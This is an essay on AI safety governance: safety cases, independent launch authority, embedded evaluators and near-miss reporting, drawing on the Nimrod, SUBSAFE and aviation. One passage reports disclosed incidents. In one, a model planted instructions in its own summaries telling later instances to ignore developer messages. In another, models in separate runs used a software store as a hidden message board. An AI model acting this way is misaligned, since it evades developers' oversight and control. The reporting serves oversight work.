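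Engineers in dangerous industries have used safety cases for decades, but one of the best-known examples is a failure. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct. Engineers had added the refuelling equipment and part of the duct system at different times, and the combination put fuel near a source of heat.

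BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, and the Ministry of Defence had produced a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in 2009. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for thirty years, much as NASA's managers had taken comfort from 87 safe flights. They treated the safety case as paperwork to support that assumption.

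Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. He concluded that a competent one would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident. He recommended making the documents shorter and easier to understand, and renaming them "risk cases" so that writers would look for danger instead of reassurance.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. This is still mostly a plan. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each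 new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety cases for AI alignment differ significantly from established practice in safety-critical industries, which limits their effectiveness. Mylius argues that without a systematic search for hazards, nobody can be confident that a safety case covers every serious one. A polished safety case about the wrong hazards would be little better than the Nimrod's.

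When a company needs a safety case to continue an expensive training run, familiar commercial pressure also gives its staff a strong reason to decide that the model is safe before they write the argument. Someone who can reject the argument without harming their own interests therefore has to read it.

### Who can stop a release?

A finding is launch-blocking if it stops a release regardless of the other results. In 2025, OpenAI promised to treat more kinds of behaviour as launch-blocking. This promise is most useful if the person who applies it is not also responsible for meeting the launch date.

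The United States Navy has the most impressive record of this kind. In 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a test dive, killing 129 people. The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, which certifies the systems that keep water out of a submarine and let it surface. The manager responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among options that a separate technical authority has accepted, and a third group checks the evidence.

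Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. It has lost one since, Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. At the old rate, it would have lost about twenty more. The difference is too large to be chance, although better designs and training may explain part of it. SUBSAFE also depends on strict quality control, with written evidence for each critical part, so its record is evidence for quality work as well as independence.

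Safety reviewers can be independent in name only, as NASA's safety staff were when they depended on the shuttle programme for money. Independent reviewers can also run out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed American framework that would require CAISI, a government AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if the centre had enough staff to finish its evaluations on time.

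At AI companies, the main checks have been internal. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes an OpenAI advisory group that reports to the company's leaders and a board committee, several review councils at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's procedure for referring high-risk cases to its board and to a trust that helps oversee the company. These bodies are outside the product teams, but they belong to companies that lose money when a release is late.

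Since September 2026, outside evaluators have begun working inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says this is needed because tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, also points out that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by questioning a model.

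Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have this access and that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings from what they publish.

Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Such funding would be better because an evaluator who hopes to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient.

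OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that models have not tried to do so in internal use. This resembles a safety case review because Apollo has specific claims to disprove.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the terms fell short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

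Giving evaluators access does not give them authority over a company's decisions. Anthropic describes its embedded evaluators as people who assess, verify and report, and the company remains responsible for the safety of its models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlined legislation based on five principles, one of which would require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators. The government could also block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Amodei argued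 that voluntary measures are not enough because a single careless company could endanger the public.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may do research to improve later models. It also postponed training its next model from November to January so it could work on security and alignment. Both decisions slow its development of new models, but Anthropic can reverse them itself. The legislation is only an outline. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have promised to make AI a priority, but a public affairs professor told Stanton that he expected President Trump to veto any regulation.

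### Learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's. Transocean similarly failed to tell the crew at Macondo about a near miss elsewhere before the blowout there.

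American aviation responded with a national reporting scheme, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA is not the regulator, and its staff remove names from the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Flying has become much safer since then, but so many other things have improved that nobody can say how much the scheme contributed.

These reporting schemes depend on trust. At Texas City, workers feared the consequences of reporting incidents. A company can also ruin a scheme by setting a target for fewer reports, since the easiest way to meet it is not to report incidents. A rise in reports may mean more danger or more honesty, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

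OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set up a similar process in September 2026. Any employee can flag a suspected case for review by safety and alignment staff. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, but complex cases may take longer. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that an employee who thinks an incident should be public but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

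The first six reports describe events that a crash count would miss. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own summaries telling its later self to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, models in supposedly separate training runs used an internal software store as a message board, which resembles what the agents did before the attack on Hugging Face. A company that investigated the message board as a curiosity would repeat GM's mistake with the stalling cars.

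The earliest of the six incidents happened in October 2025, eleven months before the public heard of it. The scheme is also voluntary, and OpenAI decides what to disclose. Its alignment research lead, Kai Chen, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

Much of what OpenAI disclosed voluntarily might fall outside the reporting requirements of California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident the law lists involve harm that has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially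 increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its deadlines for a first report depend on severity: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. These deadlines get the worst cases to a regulator sooner, but a near miss that fits none of the categories may go unreported.

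### Does a separate track neglect everything else?

These laws have encouraged developers to handle catastrophic risk separately from ordinary product testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "catastrophic" risks under California's law and "systemic" risks under the EU's. It applies to OpenAI's released models and in some cases to internal use, where a model might get around human oversight. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis for managing the most serious risks.

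Anthropic publishes risk reports as well as system cards. A risk report covers the company's overall position, including how it uses its models and how well it monitors them, rather than only one model's test results. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring every frontier developer to publish such reports regularly and have at least one qualified outsider review them. This would go beyond the laws of California and New York.

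Khlaaf and others object that a separate track for catastrophes draws attention away from harm that is already happening. *Mind the Gap* (2024), which she wrote with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that concern about hypothetical AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has obscured the use of commercial AI models in military surveillance and targeting. Legal definitions give the objection some force. In California, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a chatbot that contributed to one suicide a week would never reach the threshold.

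Tracking severe failures separately doesn't require ignoring everyday ones. Refineries kept counting everyday injuries when they began to count leaks, and the API leaves falls out of its tiers without suggesting that falls are unimportant. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI did not reduce concern about its immediate harms.

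But attention inside a company is more limited than public concern. If a safety team of twenty spends the month on bioweapons, nobody on it is studying what the chatbot tells lonely teenagers. The reply therefore works only if a separate team handles everyday harm and can itself delay a release.

The opposite worry is that product teams will stop caring about danger once it is somebody else's job. Deming made a similar complaint about factories that relied on inspectors. One example is the Nimrod, whose safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported BAE Systems' work without reading its reports, so QinetiQ's approval falsely reassured everyone else.

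SUBSAFE keeps both groups responsible. The people who build a submarine must produce evidence that their work is sound, and independent staff decide whether to accept it. An AI company could likewise require the product team to write the safety case for its own release and let someone outside the team reject it. The engineers would then have to look for dangers themselves, because they could not launch until they had answered questions about them.
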